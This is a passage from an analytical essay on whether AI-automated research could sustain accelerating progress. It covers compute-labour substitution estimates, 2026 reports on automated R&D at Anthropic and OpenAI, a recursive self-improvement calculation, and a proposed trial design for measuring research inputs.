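Whitfill and Wu call all these results qualitatively similar, but the elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, unlike the others. Its standard error is about 0.1, so it is more consistent with Cobb-Douglas, which has the stricter condition, than with strong substitution.

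Whitfill and Wu also argue that if raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ, but it does. This test is weaker than it looks because they set research compute to a third of training compute. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the second equation, and the number of near-frontier experiments is constant apart from x, so the estimate depends entirely on how staff numbers moved with relative prices. They acknowledge that this version could be badly wrong for that reason.

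### Whether ideas need testing near full scale

The second specification is right if researchers have to test ideas at close to the scale at which developers will use them. Small-scale results can mislead, as they did when Kaplan and colleagues derived their allocation rule largely from small models. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the rule mostly with smaller runs, but they still tested the result at Gopher's scale.

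Researchers who doubt that compute is such a constraint reply that most tests can be much smaller. If runs at one thousandth of full scale are reliable, a developer can test a thousand ideas with the compute needed for one full-scale run. But Whitfill and Wu's model already accounts for this, and a constant x changes neither σ nor the conditions for accelerating growth. Small experiments would remove the limit only if x kept rising, which would require AI researchers to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

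That may happen, since scaling laws were an improvement of this kind. But small runs give researchers little evidence of an advantage that appears only at large scale. The MIT team estimates that most of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM appears only at large scale.

Better researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully. If nine out of ten trials find nothing useful, someone who could identify the tenth in advance would make ten times as many discoveries with the same compute. Once no trials are wasted, better judgement can't improve the success rate. It could still produce more valuable ideas, though, and the limit on that improvement is harder to identify.

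Some of the gain could come from less impressive work. If AI agents restarted failed jobs and found bugs overnight, they might raise the utilization of experiment processors from 15% to 30%, doubling the number of experiments. This gain is also limited, because utilization can't exceed 100%.

These replies make it plausible that labour could get several times as much out of a fixed stock of processors. They don't establish that σ is above 1, because most of the gains they describe run out, as gains do when inputs are complements. Better extrapolation is the main candidate for a gain that would not run out.

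*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a different limit, the shortage of human researchers. In its model, better AI gets more research out of each unit of compute and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. The model leaves out bottlenecks in experiment compute, so it can show when AI would overcome the shortage of researchers but not whether experiment compute would then limit progress.

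### What automated research in 2026 shows

Developers have begun to automate their own research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. These percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. It cautioned that overall progress would probably grow more slowly than these measures because research has many potential bottlenecks. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimated that agents' success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training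 runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If the two losses are equally bad and research input takes the Cobb-Douglas form, then

0.7^κ = 0.6^(1−κ)

which gives κ = 0.59. This is almost the same as the share calculated from OpenAI's spending in 2024. Either loss would reduce research input by 19%, so the agents would be worth about 23% more research input. These are medians of opinions about a hypothetical exchange, and the agreement with the spending data may be partly luck.

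Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to calculate whether the feedback from AI to AI research is strong enough to sustain an acceleration with all outside inputs fixed. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which comes from the same benchmark method as the Rosetta Stone estimate. Their condition is

r × (gain in research input per index point) × (index points per unit of log efficiency) > 1

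They set r to 1 because training efficiency, staff and compute were all growing about threefold a year. They estimate from past models that a one-unit rise in the logarithm of efficiency, a factor of about 2.7, adds 6.5 index points. Each point must then increase research input by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. On these numbers, each round of improvement is a little under 60% as large as the one before, so the process is not self-sustaining. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to be increasing.

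The result is sensitive to the measured rate of progress. Anson Ho estimates that efficiency grows tenfold a year when post-training is included. At that rate, r would be 2.1 and the required gain would be only 7% per point, so the same 9% would be enough. Crediting half of that growth to purchased data would raise the requirement back to about 15%.

If experiment compute stays the same, making staff four times as productive raises research input less than fourfold. With κ = 0.6 and the Cobb-Douglas form, research input rises by a factor of 4^0.4, or 1.7. That is 3.5% per index point, which is below even the 7% requirement. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point without quantifying it.

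Neither Anthropic's figures nor this calculation can isolate the effect of labour, because compute was growing too. Anthropic's compute spending on training, research and internal use was about five times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, also estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. If progress had doubled, extra compute might have been the reason. Progress didn't double, which may mean that Claude contributed little or that research became harder just as Claude began to help.

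In Cunningham and colleagues' analysis, staff and compute grow at the same rate, so any set of weights gives the same total. This makes the total easy to calculate, but it also means the total cannot show how much either input contributed.

Coding agents also run on compute. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values OpenAI's use of agents at the prices it charges customers. A developer that moves processors from experiments to agents exchanges research capital for research labour, but a single figure for research compute would not show the shift.

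### Varying researchers and compute separately

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. Because this would be expensive, they propose using AI agents as the extra labour. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

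Doubling is probably too small a change to reveal σ. If compute and labour start with equal weights and compute stays fixed, the constant-elasticity formula gives these increases in research input:

| σ | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.46-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 1 | 1.41-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.33-fold | 1.8-fold |
| close to 0 | none | none |

Few managers could tell 1.41-fold from 1.33-fold, and it would be hard to do so in a small trial. A tenfold change separates the cases much better. Such a change would be impractical with human researchers but not with AI agents, provided that the experimenters recorded the compute for running the agents separately from the compute for experiments.

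A useful design would have four groups of teams: one with ordinary resources, one with ten times the labour, one with ten times the experiment compute and one with ten times both. The last group is necessary because extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. That group's research input rises tenfold whatever σ is, so if it makes only four times as much progress, λ is about 0.6. The experimenters can then use that value to interpret the other groups' results.

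To distinguish between Whitfill and Wu's two specifications, the experimenters would also have to vary the size of the model that each team is trying to improve. Two teams might have the same staff and experiment compute, but one would try to improve a model ten times larger. They should make similar progress if only raw compute matters, but the team with the larger model should fall behind if researchers need experiments near full scale. The experimenters should measure progress by the compute that each team's methods save in a full-size run, because an improvement that works only in small models would otherwise count as a success.

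Such a trial would last months and barely change the overall level of technology. It could therefore provide estimates of λ, κ and σ, but little evidence about β, the rate at which further progress becomes harder, which is needed to estimate r.
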